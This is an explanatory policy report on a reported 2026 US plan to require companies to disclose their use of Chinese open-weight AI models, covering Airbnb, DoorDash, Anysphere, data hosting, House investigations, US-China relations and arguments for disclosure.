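# The reported US plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI

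## What Reuters reported

Several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, release artificial intelligence models that anyone can download and run. American businesses use them for work such as answering customers and reviewing code, mostly because they cost less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's products and perform well enough. Many people in Washington have concerns ranging from the safety of customers' data to a lasting dependence on Chinese technology, and officials also accuse some of the developers of copying American models. But by November 2026, the federal government had not restricted or punished those developers.

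Reuters (November 2026) reported on 18 November that the Trump administration was considering making US companies disclose their use of Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, later reprinted by AsiaOne). Three unnamed people told Reuters that the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had discussed a plan that would require companies such as Airbnb to post this information on their websites. The aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

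Reuters reported little else about the plan itself. It added that officials were looking at a "name and shame" campaign, which would let them keep to the administration's general stance against regulating AI. Reuters put the phrase in quotation marks without attributing it to anyone, so it may be an official's description or only a familiar expression.

Reuters used the tentative words "discussed" and "considering." It said it could not tell whether the idea was gaining support in the administration or would go through formal rulemaking, in which a federal agency proposes a binding rule, takes public comments and then issues a final version. Two offices may have been seriously drafting a policy, or a few officials may just as easily have raised an idea that their superiors would drop a week later.

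The scope is just as unclear. Airbnb is the only company that Reuters' sources reportedly gave as an example. The Jerusalem Post's version of the story, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, adds DoorDash in a summary line at the top, but in the text the sources mention only Airbnb. Nobody has said whether the requirement would apply to every business or only to large ones, or whether it would cover a tool that only a company's own engineers use. Reuters reported no penalty for failing to disclose, no wording for the notice and no starting date. The plan as described covers companies but not the government, although Reuters had found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations.

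No official confirmed or denied the reported plan on the record. The White House, the Treasury and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington said Beijing opposes the politicising of trade and technology, which would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". It added that Beijing would safeguard the lawful rights of Chinese businesses. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the news.

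Airbnb gave the most detailed reply. It said its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses "only a limited number of China-origin models", all of them open-source. It said it runs these only through approved service providers based in the United States, which keeps "data and operations separate and protected".

### The companies in the story

Airbnb's app has an automated customer-service agent. In October 2025, the company's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told Bloomberg that the agent used 13 models, from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and open-source providers. "We're relying a lot on Alibaba's Qwen model," he said, calling it very good, fast and cheap (Lung, 2025, *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app*). Airbnb also used OpenAI's newest models, but not much in the live service, because faster and cheaper ones were available. The company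 credited the agent with a 15% fall in the number of users who needed a human representative. By May 2026, the agent was handling 70% of customer-service tickets (Lung, *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*).

Chesky's 2025 remark that Airbnb was "relying a lot" on Qwen and the company's 2026 statement that it runs "overwhelmingly" on American models could both be true. They were made thirteen months apart, and Chesky was talking about one product, while the later statement covers all of Airbnb's AI activity. But the company put no number on either claim, so an outsider cannot tell whether Airbnb cut back on Qwen or only changed what it was counting.

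The Reuters story mentions Anysphere because the company based its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, Moonshot AI's model. Anysphere makes Cursor, an AI programming assistant that dates from 2023. SpaceX bought Anysphere for $60 billion in a deal that took effect on 14 August 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

Andy Fang, co-founder of the food-delivery company DoorDash, said in July 2026 that an internal code-review system sent harder tasks to an American model and lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. DoorDash said this combination cost less than the all-Anthropic setup it replaced and did better on the company's own coding test.

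The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the select committee on China had already demanded documents from all three companies about their use of Chinese models, writing to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and to DoorDash on 31 July. DoorDash, SpaceX and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns the news agency, also uses Qwen. A spokeswoman told Reuters that the company had "substantially retrained" the model to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality, and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure.

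### Weights, hosts and tokens

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model from 2025, has 685 billion parameters, according to Amazon. To use a model, someone loads those numbers into the memory of powerful processors and feeds in some text, and software calculates a reply.

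OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models but keep the weights private. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, defines such weights as "public, downloadable, and customizable". Airbnb and Chesky use "open-source" to mean much the same thing, though strictly the term requires more than the weights, such as the code used in training. American companies publish open-weight models too, and Reuters listed Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam.

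Publishing a model's weights separates jobs that one company would otherwise tend to do itself. The developer trains the model, as Alibaba does with Qwen, the host runs it on its servers, and the deployer builds it into a product or an internal system, as Airbnb has done. The developer of a closed model usually hosts it or picks a cloud company to do so. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can host the model, and the developer may never learn who is using it.

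Most deployers reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's servers and get replies. The term causes some confusion in this debate. In their letter to Airbnb, the House committees asked whether the company reached each Chinese model "via API", ran it on its own infrastructure or went through a "third-party inference provider" (inference means running a trained model). The committees wanted to know who operated the servers, but an American host normally offers an API too, so "via API" alone doesn't identify the operator.

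Anyone can also train an open-weight model further on new material, as Thomson Reuters did with Qwen. This changes the original weights and produces a derived model. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, often a small model on those of a large one, and so avoids part of the cost of building a capable system. This requires access to the other model's answers but not its weights. Developers routinely distil their own models without objection. The dispute between Washington and the Chinese companies is over distilling American models against the wishes of the firms that sell them.

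Reuters reported that Chinese models took the top three places in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That ranking counts tokens, not customers or money. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and both usage and prices are measured in them. A token is often a word or a piece of one. Amazon equates 262,000 tokens with about 200,000 words, so four tokens make roughly three words of English.

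### Where the data goes

Suppose a guest tells Airbnb's agent that her flight has been cancelled and she needs to move her stay by two days. To give a useful answer, the model needs more than her message, so the agent's software might also send the booking details, the host's cancellation terms and Airbnb's own instructions to the servers where the model runs. The data is encrypted on the way, but the servers have to decrypt it to process it, so whoever controls them could read and keep it. Airbnb could set up Qwen in any of three ways.

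Airbnb could call Alibaba's own servers. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes*, the request goes to a region the customer has chosen, which stores it and forwards it to machines that compute the answer. The answer returns to that region, which also stores it and passes it on to the customer. If Airbnb chose the Beijing region, the guest's message and booking details would be stored in Beijing. The computing would also take place only in mainland China, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Select region and deployment mode* (2026).

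The House committees had this arrangement in mind when they warned Airbnb about data. They wrote that a single request reveals little, but many together can expose business secrets, security arrangements and user information, and that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

Using Alibaba Cloud does not require sending data to China, however. The company also offered a mode that stores data in Virginia and computes only within the United States. Another mode stores data in Virginia but may compute anywhere in the world, including mainland China, which the Singapore option excludes. Two American Alibaba customers can therefore have quite different exposure. Even the US-only mode would not satisfy the committees, because they asked Airbnb about the legal position of every company in the chain as well as the location of the servers, and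 the servers in Virginia would still belong to a Chinese firm.

Airbnb says it does none of this. Chesky told Bloomberg in May that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba or of any other Chinese company and gave them no data. The company's statement to Reuters points to a second arrangement, in which the deployer rents the model from an American host. Amazon is one such host, and its cloud business offers both Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. In AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon explains that it copies each developer's model and software into accounts that its own staff operate. The developers cannot get into those accounts, and so have no access to customers' requests, to the replies or to the logs. The guest's message would travel from Airbnb to Amazon and back, and Alibaba would receive nothing. (Airbnb did not name its providers in the statement, so Amazon serves here only as an example.)

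Chesky made the point more broadly: "An open-source model does not have access to data." This is a fair reply to the fear that Alibaba is reading guests' messages, since a file of weights does not send data back to the company that made it. Taken literally, though, the sentence is wrong, because a model has to process a guest's data to answer her, and whoever hosts the model has to hold that data while it does.

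Reuters' sources named Airbnb as the kind of company the plan would cover, and Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only with American providers. If both are right, a company would have to tell the public it uses Chinese models even if no customer's data ever reached a Chinese firm. That fits the plan's stated purpose of reducing reliance on Chinese models in general much better than it fits a narrower concern with privacy, though the officials may not yet have thought about the difference.

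The third way is for Airbnb to download Qwen and run it on machines it controls, as Thomson Reuters says it does. The guest's message then never leaves Airbnb's systems. This requires hardware and skilled staff. DeepSeek-V3.1's 685 billion parameters would fill about 685 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer has, although developers also publish much smaller models; one version of Qwen3 has 32 billion. Companies that lack the staff tend to rent instead, and Amazon advertises its service to them as a way to do without that staff.

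By the summer, the House committees had accepted part of this reasoning. In a joint letter to DoorDash, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the select committee acknowledged that a company may reduce some of the risks to its data, and some of its dependence on a supplier, by running open weights on infrastructure it chooses. Their remaining questions were about the model itself: how Moonshot had acquired Kimi's capabilities, whether the files were trustworthy, and how the model would behave once DoorDash gave it access to source code and development tools.

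## How the administration came to consider disclosure

Officials had been arguing about Chinese models for more than a year before Reuters reported the disclosure plan, and the measures they first discussed were much tougher. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, published in July 2026, described four of them, all from 2025, none of which went ahead.

### The measures of 2025

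The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which American companies may not export without a licence. Axios wrote that this would in effect cut off American access to the developers' technology. That seems doubtful for open weights, because the list governs what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads a public file sends it nothing of value. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is already on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Yet *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) described how the American AI company Hugging Face ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware that summer to investigate a break-in, after the safety guardrails on leading closed models hindered the work. A listing would hurt a developer mainly by cutting it off from American chips and software,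 though it might also scare away customers who are unsure what the law allows.

The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House Office of the National Cyber Director considered publishing a warning about Chinese AI developers. The warning would not have been binding, but Axios' source thought it would have discouraged American companies from using those developers' models.

The White House also considered an executive order that would have let American companies run Chinese models on their servers only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Few companies could honestly give that guarantee for any complicated software. Amazon would probably have stopped offering Qwen and DeepSeek, and a company running Qwen on its own machines would also have had to give the guarantee or stop.

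In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules inside the administration that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. Axios did not name the powers, but its description fits the department's ICTS rules, which let it restrict information and communications technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control.

Axios reported that officials who feared regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four efforts. Some of these opponents had since left, though Axios named only Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had gone by July 2026. After these departures, the officials most worried about national security became more vocal, and support for a ban was growing again. But the opponents still had the support of David Sacks, who was advising the White House from outside. He wrote on X that the leading closed labs wanted the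 government "to eliminate their open-source competition". One of Axios' sources said that every three to five months, those labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models.

This history is thinly sourced. One unnamed person described the first three measures and another described the fourth. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios.

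Reuters had already reported a different obstacle to the Entity List additions. According to its June 2026 story, reprinted by Malay Mail as *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, a committee of several departments had approved DeepSeek and many other companies for the list in 2025, but Commerce never published the additions. Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary for industry and security, had tried to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared raising tensions with Beijing. By June, Commerce had added nobody to the list for eight months. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said this was the longest gap in more than a decade.

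The Entity List proposal seems to have got further than Axios' account suggests, and to have stopped for a different reason. Both accounts could be right if they describe different officials or different stages. It matters which obstacle was bigger, because Krishnan's departure weakened the opposition to regulation inside the White House but did nothing to ease Kessler's reported worry about Beijing.

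### The House investigation

While the administration held back, the two House committees opened their investigation in April 2026 with the letters to Airbnb and Anysphere. In December 2025, their chairmen, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security, had joined other Republicans in urging the Department of War to list the developer DeepSeek as a Chinese military company, a listing that would restrict the department's ability to contract with it.

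The first letters were accusatory. The chairmen told Airbnb, which used one of these models in its customer-service agent, that American firms adopting them are "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) reproduces the passage. It also quotes Moolenaar calling the systems "Chinese Communist AI models" and saying that Airbnb's and Anysphere's decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day".

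Three months later, the chairmen wrote to DoorDash in a different tone. They recognised that companies may have good commercial reasons to choose Chinese open-weight models, because the models are capable, cheap and adaptable, and offer an alternative to a small number of closed American providers. They described their talks with Airbnb and Anysphere as productive. They still regarded growing dependence on Chinese developers as a national security concern, but now wanted "appropriately tailored safeguards" for sensitive and high-risk uses.

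The two committees published different versions of the letter's main policy sentence. The chairmen say in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) that federal policy should "scrutinize" companies' reliance on Chinese models and strengthen American alternatives. In the version from the House Select Committee on China, they say it should "reduce" that reliance "by strengthening" the alternatives. One may be an earlier draft, but a disclosure rule would suit the first wording, while the second points towards making better and cheaper American models.

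The chairmen did not explain why their tone had changed. One possible reason is the conversations with the companies. Another is Kimi K3, a new model that Moonshot AI had released two weeks before the DoorDash letter. It made the commercial case for Chinese models harder to dismiss.

### Kimi K3 and the threats of July

Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July and promised to release the weights on 27 July. Uren reported that K3 ranked third on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, second on another from Vals AI, and first on a leaderboard for front-end coding. Moonshot itself said the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

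Senior officials responded within days. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that when such campaigns amount to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and a State Department under secretary, Jacob Helberg, made similar accusations.

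These statements left the officials considerable discretion, although they sounded like the start of a crackdown and Uren thought it "seems certain" that some Chinese companies would go on the Entity List. Bessent's threat depended on a finding of theft and was directed at developers, so it did not apply to American companies that had already downloaded a model. Kratsios said in the same statement that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem". The same week, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of K3. They found that it was well below other leading models in its ability to carry out cyberattacks, which weakened any argument for emergency action on security grounds.

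Neither the sanctions nor the listings had followed by the time of the Reuters report in November. If Krishnan and his allies had been the main obstacle, their departure, combined with K3, should have led to some action by then. The lack of action is some evidence that the administration had other reasons to hold back.

### A framework without open models

One of those reasons became clearer in August, when the White House finalised a framework for testing advanced AI models. Developers may voluntarily submit closed models before release for government review under agreed security terms. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the document. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the framework explicitly states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release.

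The framework would have been poorly suited to dealing with Moonshot anyway, because it depends on developers wanting to stay on good terms with Washington. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He said officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately, as a matter of access and government procurement.

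But leaving open models out also showed that the administration wanted to protect them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, pointed to the "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. He thought officials seemed more afraid of a few closed American labs dominating AI than of Chinese competition. As long as that overlap lasts, a policy that protects open models will also protect Chinese ones, unless the government treats models differently by country of origin.

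In September, the administration published a security advisory in which the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) listed the six companies the agencies named: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reported that the agencies warned American developers to protect their work. A security advisory had been among the ideas the administration dropped in 2025, but that one would have discouraged American businesses from using Chinese models.

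A bill that moved forward in Congress that month would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

Nobody has said publicly when officials first considered disclosure, but they were already discussing something close to it in July. A person familiar with the government's deliberations described to Axios a process "slower and more durable" than a ban, and mentioned procurement rules, threats of Entity List action and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. The "name and shame" campaign in the Reuters story sounds much like that public pressure.

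Disclosure avoids several difficulties that had stopped the earlier ideas. Officials would not have to prove theft or blacklist a Chinese company, and hosts would not have to guarantee anything. But it would still be a new requirement on American businesses, so an official who opposed the 2025 measures as regulation could oppose it too.

### The truce with Beijing

Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, during a trade truce that both governments wanted to keep. China has considerable leverage because it dominates the supply of rare earth minerals that American defence, car and chip companies need. The two leaders were also trying to cooperate on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), published in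 October alongside an interview with Bessent, reported that Washington would also propose a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI emergencies. Bessent had threatened Chinese developers with sanctions in July, but by November his department was discussing the milder disclosure plan.

Yet the administration was willing to use export controls against those same developers. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent time on such chips in other countries. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to close that gap. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that overseas data centres serving companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil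 face additional licensing requirements. The rule took effect immediately, on the day Trump left for Asia to see Xi.

Given that timing, fear of Beijing was probably not the only thing protecting Chinese models from restrictions. The chip rule extended an existing policy, and much of its burden fell on Chinese developers and foreign data centres. A restriction on models would have been new, and it would have raised bills for American companies such as DoorDash.

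A scandal had also made the issue of chips more urgent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed International. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had said publicly that the Commerce Department was late in restricting exports to the company.

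Still, Trump said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed even the Megaspeed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. He added that he understood "both sides of it".

The chip rule may affect American users of Chinese models anyway. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash could keep the models they had already downloaded but would wait longer for better ones.

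Reuters published its story about disclosure in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, on 19 November. Xi called for more communication between the two countries on AI's security risks, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The leaders also agreed to maintain the trade truce, which was due to expire in January, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. With the truce so close to its end date, officials had good reason to prefer a measure that formally applied only to American companies.

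### After the Reuters report

No official statement, draft or denial had appeared by early December 2026, so Reuters' three unnamed sources were still the only public evidence that the administration was considering the plan.

On 20 November, the two House committees published the results of their investigation as *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The chairmen's foreword repeated some of the alarm of April and compared Chinese AI to the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress later paid to remove from American networks. But the findings kept the concession from the DoorDash letter. The committees concluded that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption, and that the United States had no open-weight competitor at the price and performance customers wanted. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation, in the parts of the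 report it reviewed, that Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere had broken the law.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the committees' 12 recommendations. The committees want an American open-weight initiative, a standard for establishing where models come from, and systematic testing of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These bans would go well beyond disclosure but leave most commercial uses alone.

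The recommendation closest to the reported plan is an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the models and other components inside a product. Such inventories are normally for buyers and security staff. A hospital could use one to find out that a supplier's scheduling software contains Qwen. It might not learn this from a notice on the supplier's website that the company uses Chinese AI somewhere in its business.

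After the Reuters report, two senior House Republicans also urged Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. They warned that China's growing dominance threatened American economic security.

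## The case for requiring disclosure

John Moolenaar was the only politician Reuters quoted in favour of the disclosure plan. In a statement that AsiaOne reprinted, he called disclosure "an important step in managing the potential risks" of Chinese open-weight models spreading in the United States. He added that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

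That addition addresses the defence companies usually give. Airbnb told Reuters where its models run and who can see the data, but Moolenaar is also worried about the developers' influence on the models, which moving Qwen to a US server would not remove. In the foreword to their November report, he and Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that a company adopting a model also takes in the influence of its developers, including their "priorities, assumptions, and choices".

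A notice on Airbnb's website would not remove the risk either, because Qwen would still give the same answers. Disclosure can reduce a risk only if somebody acts on it. A customer might go elsewhere, an agency might warn the companies affected by a flaw, or a company might change models to avoid the publicity. Moolenaar did not say which of these he had in mind, and a rule that suits one may do little for the others.

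### Earlier proposals

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the idea of disclosure nearly four months before Reuters reported the plan. In a Fox Business interview on 21 July 2026, he raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers, MeriTalk reported. Apparently in the same interview, he suggested that companies deploying Chinese models might eventually have to tell their customers. He compared this to identifying counterfeit goods, according to *Bessent Warns Chinese AI Firms Could Face US Sanctions Over IP Theft*.

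The plan may have grown out of Bessent's suggestion, since Reuters' sources said his department was one of the two offices that had discussed the plan. But he spoke of telling customers, while the later version would have companies post the information on their websites.

Others besides Bessent proposed disclosure that summer, but he is the only one of these early proposers identified by name. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists disclosure requirements among the measures that American officials floated after K3's release, but doesn't say which officials proposed which measures. The others included an emergency order restricting transactions that involve Chinese models, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in August, mentions labels for services that use Chinese models, "as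 some have suggested", without naming anyone.

Congress has considered other ways to spread the information. The September bill on open models would presumably have the government publicise the risks of Chinese models, while the AI bill of materials recommended by the House committees would inform a supplier's buyers.

### What customers are entitled to know

Bessent's comparison with counterfeits appeals to the customer's right to know what she is getting. The chairmen similarly wrote that most Americans encounter AI every day without knowing it, for example when a pharmacy texts that a prescription is ready. Airbnb's assistant, built on customised versions of Qwen, handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to the committees' findings as quoted by Bot Mutiny. Another customised model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Few of the people involved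 would know that Alibaba had trained the original model unless they had read about it in the news.

Anysphere's Cursor is a better example. The company offered Composer 2 as its own flagship model, and according to the House committees, the public learned that it was built on a Chinese model only after an independent developer identified the base. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that Anysphere had acknowledged this by April. If a bank had forbidden its programmers to use Chinese models on its source code, they could have used Composer 2 in good faith before the discovery, and the bank would have had no way to enforce its rule.

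Business customers may also care about a supplier's contracts. Under K3's licence, any company that sells access to models as a service and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. According to the August essay in Just Security, that company's customers might never see the terms. A notice that named the model would not reveal such an agreement unless the rule also required companies to disclose it.

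The counterfeit comparison is weaker than the argument it is meant to support. Selling counterfeit goods is illegal even if the seller admits what they are, so the comparison suggests a ban more than a label. It also assumes theft. Bessent said officials had found watermarks from American models in several Chinese ones, but he named no developer and gave no technical evidence, and Moonshot denies that it distilled K3 from other models. Country-of-origin labels are a closer parallel, since American law requires them on most imported goods and buyers don't generally take them as accusations.

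Supporters have to show why a model's origin matters more to customers than that of other software components. Airbnb, for example, does not normally tell guests who made the database that stores their bookings. The case is easier to make for some uses than others. A programmer giving an assistant access to a company's private code has more reason to ask where the model came from than a guest moving her stay by two days.

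If customers are entitled to know, the notice has to appear where they will see it. Airbnb could put a line in the chat window before the guest types anything, since a guest who uses the app might never see a page on Airbnb's website. Cursor could put a line in its product description or contract. A rule written for customers would have little reason to cover systems they never deal with, such as the internal code-review system in which DoorDash runs Kimi.

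### A record of who uses what

Rural phone companies had invoices for their Huawei radios, and the equipment could be counted on its masts, but a company can download Qwen without a contract with Alibaba. Bot Mutiny, citing the committees' findings, reported that Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer. The committees concluded that American companies already use Chinese models widely but "much of that use is hard to track".

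The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and another Chinese supplier, ZTE. A House committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models will be harder to find than radios, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

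DoorDash shows how much of a company's use of Chinese AI can be missing from the public record. In July, its co-founder described one system that used one Chinese model. The company later told the committees that its staff had tested, or at least downloaded, the models of six or more Chinese companies. DoorDash had authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could move most other uses almost immediately.

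That is useful information, and the committees needed a formal investigation to get it. They told DoorDash in July that they were trying to "establish the factual record" for a future policy, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. By November, they had studied three companies in seven months, and they could not do the same for every business that might have downloaded Qwen.

With a wider record, the government could warn companies running a version of Qwen if researchers found a serious flaw in it. The chairmen say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, officials could use the record to estimate which American companies would have trouble and how long they would need to switch.

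Companies could make these disclosures confidentially to the Commerce Department, listing each model's name and version, its host, what it does and how long it would take to replace. They would probably reveal more that way than on a website that competitors and potential attackers can read. If companies had to say only whether they used Chinese AI, DoorDash, with its 25 model families, could post the same sentence as a company that used one small model to sort its email.

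Either kind of report is limited to what the company knows. Before the discovery about Composer 2, an honest Cursor customer would have left Kimi off its list. Suppliers would therefore have to tell their buyers first. The committees' proposals for a bill of materials and a standard for establishing where models come from would help. One group of recommendations in their report is headed "Know What Is Running", which describes this argument better than "name and shame" does.

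### Publicity as pressure

Reuters' sources said the plan had a different purpose, to discourage companies from using Chinese models at all. A company that had to announce its use of Qwen would weigh the savings against the bad publicity, and some companies would presumably decide that an American model was worth the extra money. Others could keep using Qwen and disclose it. This approach suits an administration that dislikes regulating AI, because officials would not have to decide which uses are acceptable.

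Well before November, an OpenAI strategist predicted regulation by "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. The House chairmen had already pressured companies publicly in April by criticising Airbnb and Anysphere by name.

Supporters can fairly argue that a general rule would be better than letters to individual companies. Airbnb's chief executive had openly praised Qwen months before the committees wrote to the company, and DoorDash received its letter in the same month that its co-founder described using Kimi. Other companies may well have concluded that saying nothing is safer. A rule for everyone would remove the advantage of keeping quiet, and candid companies would no longer bear all the criticism.

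This is the only argument that depends on the disclosure being embarrassing, so it conflicts with the customer's interest in a clear explanation. Airbnb could post a notice saying that its assistant uses a model Alibaba trained, that an American company runs the model, and that Alibaba receives none of the guest's messages. If Airbnb's account of its arrangements is right, the notice would be accurate and reassuring. It would also put much less pressure on Airbnb than a bare statement that the company uses Chinese AI. The rule's drafters would have to decide whether companies could include the explanation.

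The pressure also works only if companies have an acceptable alternative. Two days after the Reuters report, Moolenaar and Garbarino asked the administration to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to have government agencies use those developers' products, The Jerusalem Post reported. Moolenaar, who described disclosure as a "step", evidently does not expect publicity to be enough by itself.

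### Labels without test results

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* dismisses labels in a single sentence, saying they "would be meaningless without the context provided by robust public evaluations". The author, who used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, is also critical of Chinese AI and wants restrictions based on test results and stronger action against the developers.

The objection is that customers learn little about risk from disclosure. If Airbnb tells a guest that its assistant uses Qwen, she learns the model's name and country of origin, but not whether it is easier to trick than an American model or whether that matters for changing a booking. She will probably fall back on whatever she already thinks about China.

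Public test results have also been slow to appear. The August essay in Just Security says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the department for months. Among major providers hosting the models, only Microsoft has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese one, according to the essay. Microsoft's documentation now says that models it does not sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

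Supporters of disclosure can reasonably reply that a label lets people look up evaluations as they appear. CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models by August, and its joint assessment of K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute took only days. A company's customers can make little use of those reports if they don't know which model the company runs. The essay's own remedy, more public testing, would therefore make labels more useful.

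But the reply works only if the label names the model, such as "Kimi K3" rather than just "Chinese AI", because CAISI tests particular models. Even then, if the company has trained the model further, as Thomson Reuters did with Qwen, results for the original may not hold for the new version. And five reports are unlikely to cover all 25 of DoorDash's model families.

The objection is mostly right for Airbnb guests, since hardly any of them will read a technical evaluation before asking for a refund. But a bank's security team might well read one before letting programmers use Cursor, and a journalist or an insurer might read one on other people's behalf.

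The objection is much weaker against a confidential record. The government can ask who uses a model before testing it, and the answers could help it decide what to test next. That would be valuable to CAISI, which is underfunded even for its current work, according to the essay.

A disclosure label can bring a company embarrassing publicity without informing anyone. A vague label might embarrass the company more than a precise one, because readers could imagine that their data was going to Beijing. If so, officials who mainly wanted to discourage the use of Chinese models would have little reason to make the label more precise.

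## The case for restricting Chinese models

A disclosure rule would let companies decide for themselves whether to use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, could post its notice, put up with some bad headlines and keep using Qwen. Some politicians and analysts want the government to decide instead, at least for the riskier uses, and were proposing ways to do so months before Reuters reported the disclosure plan.

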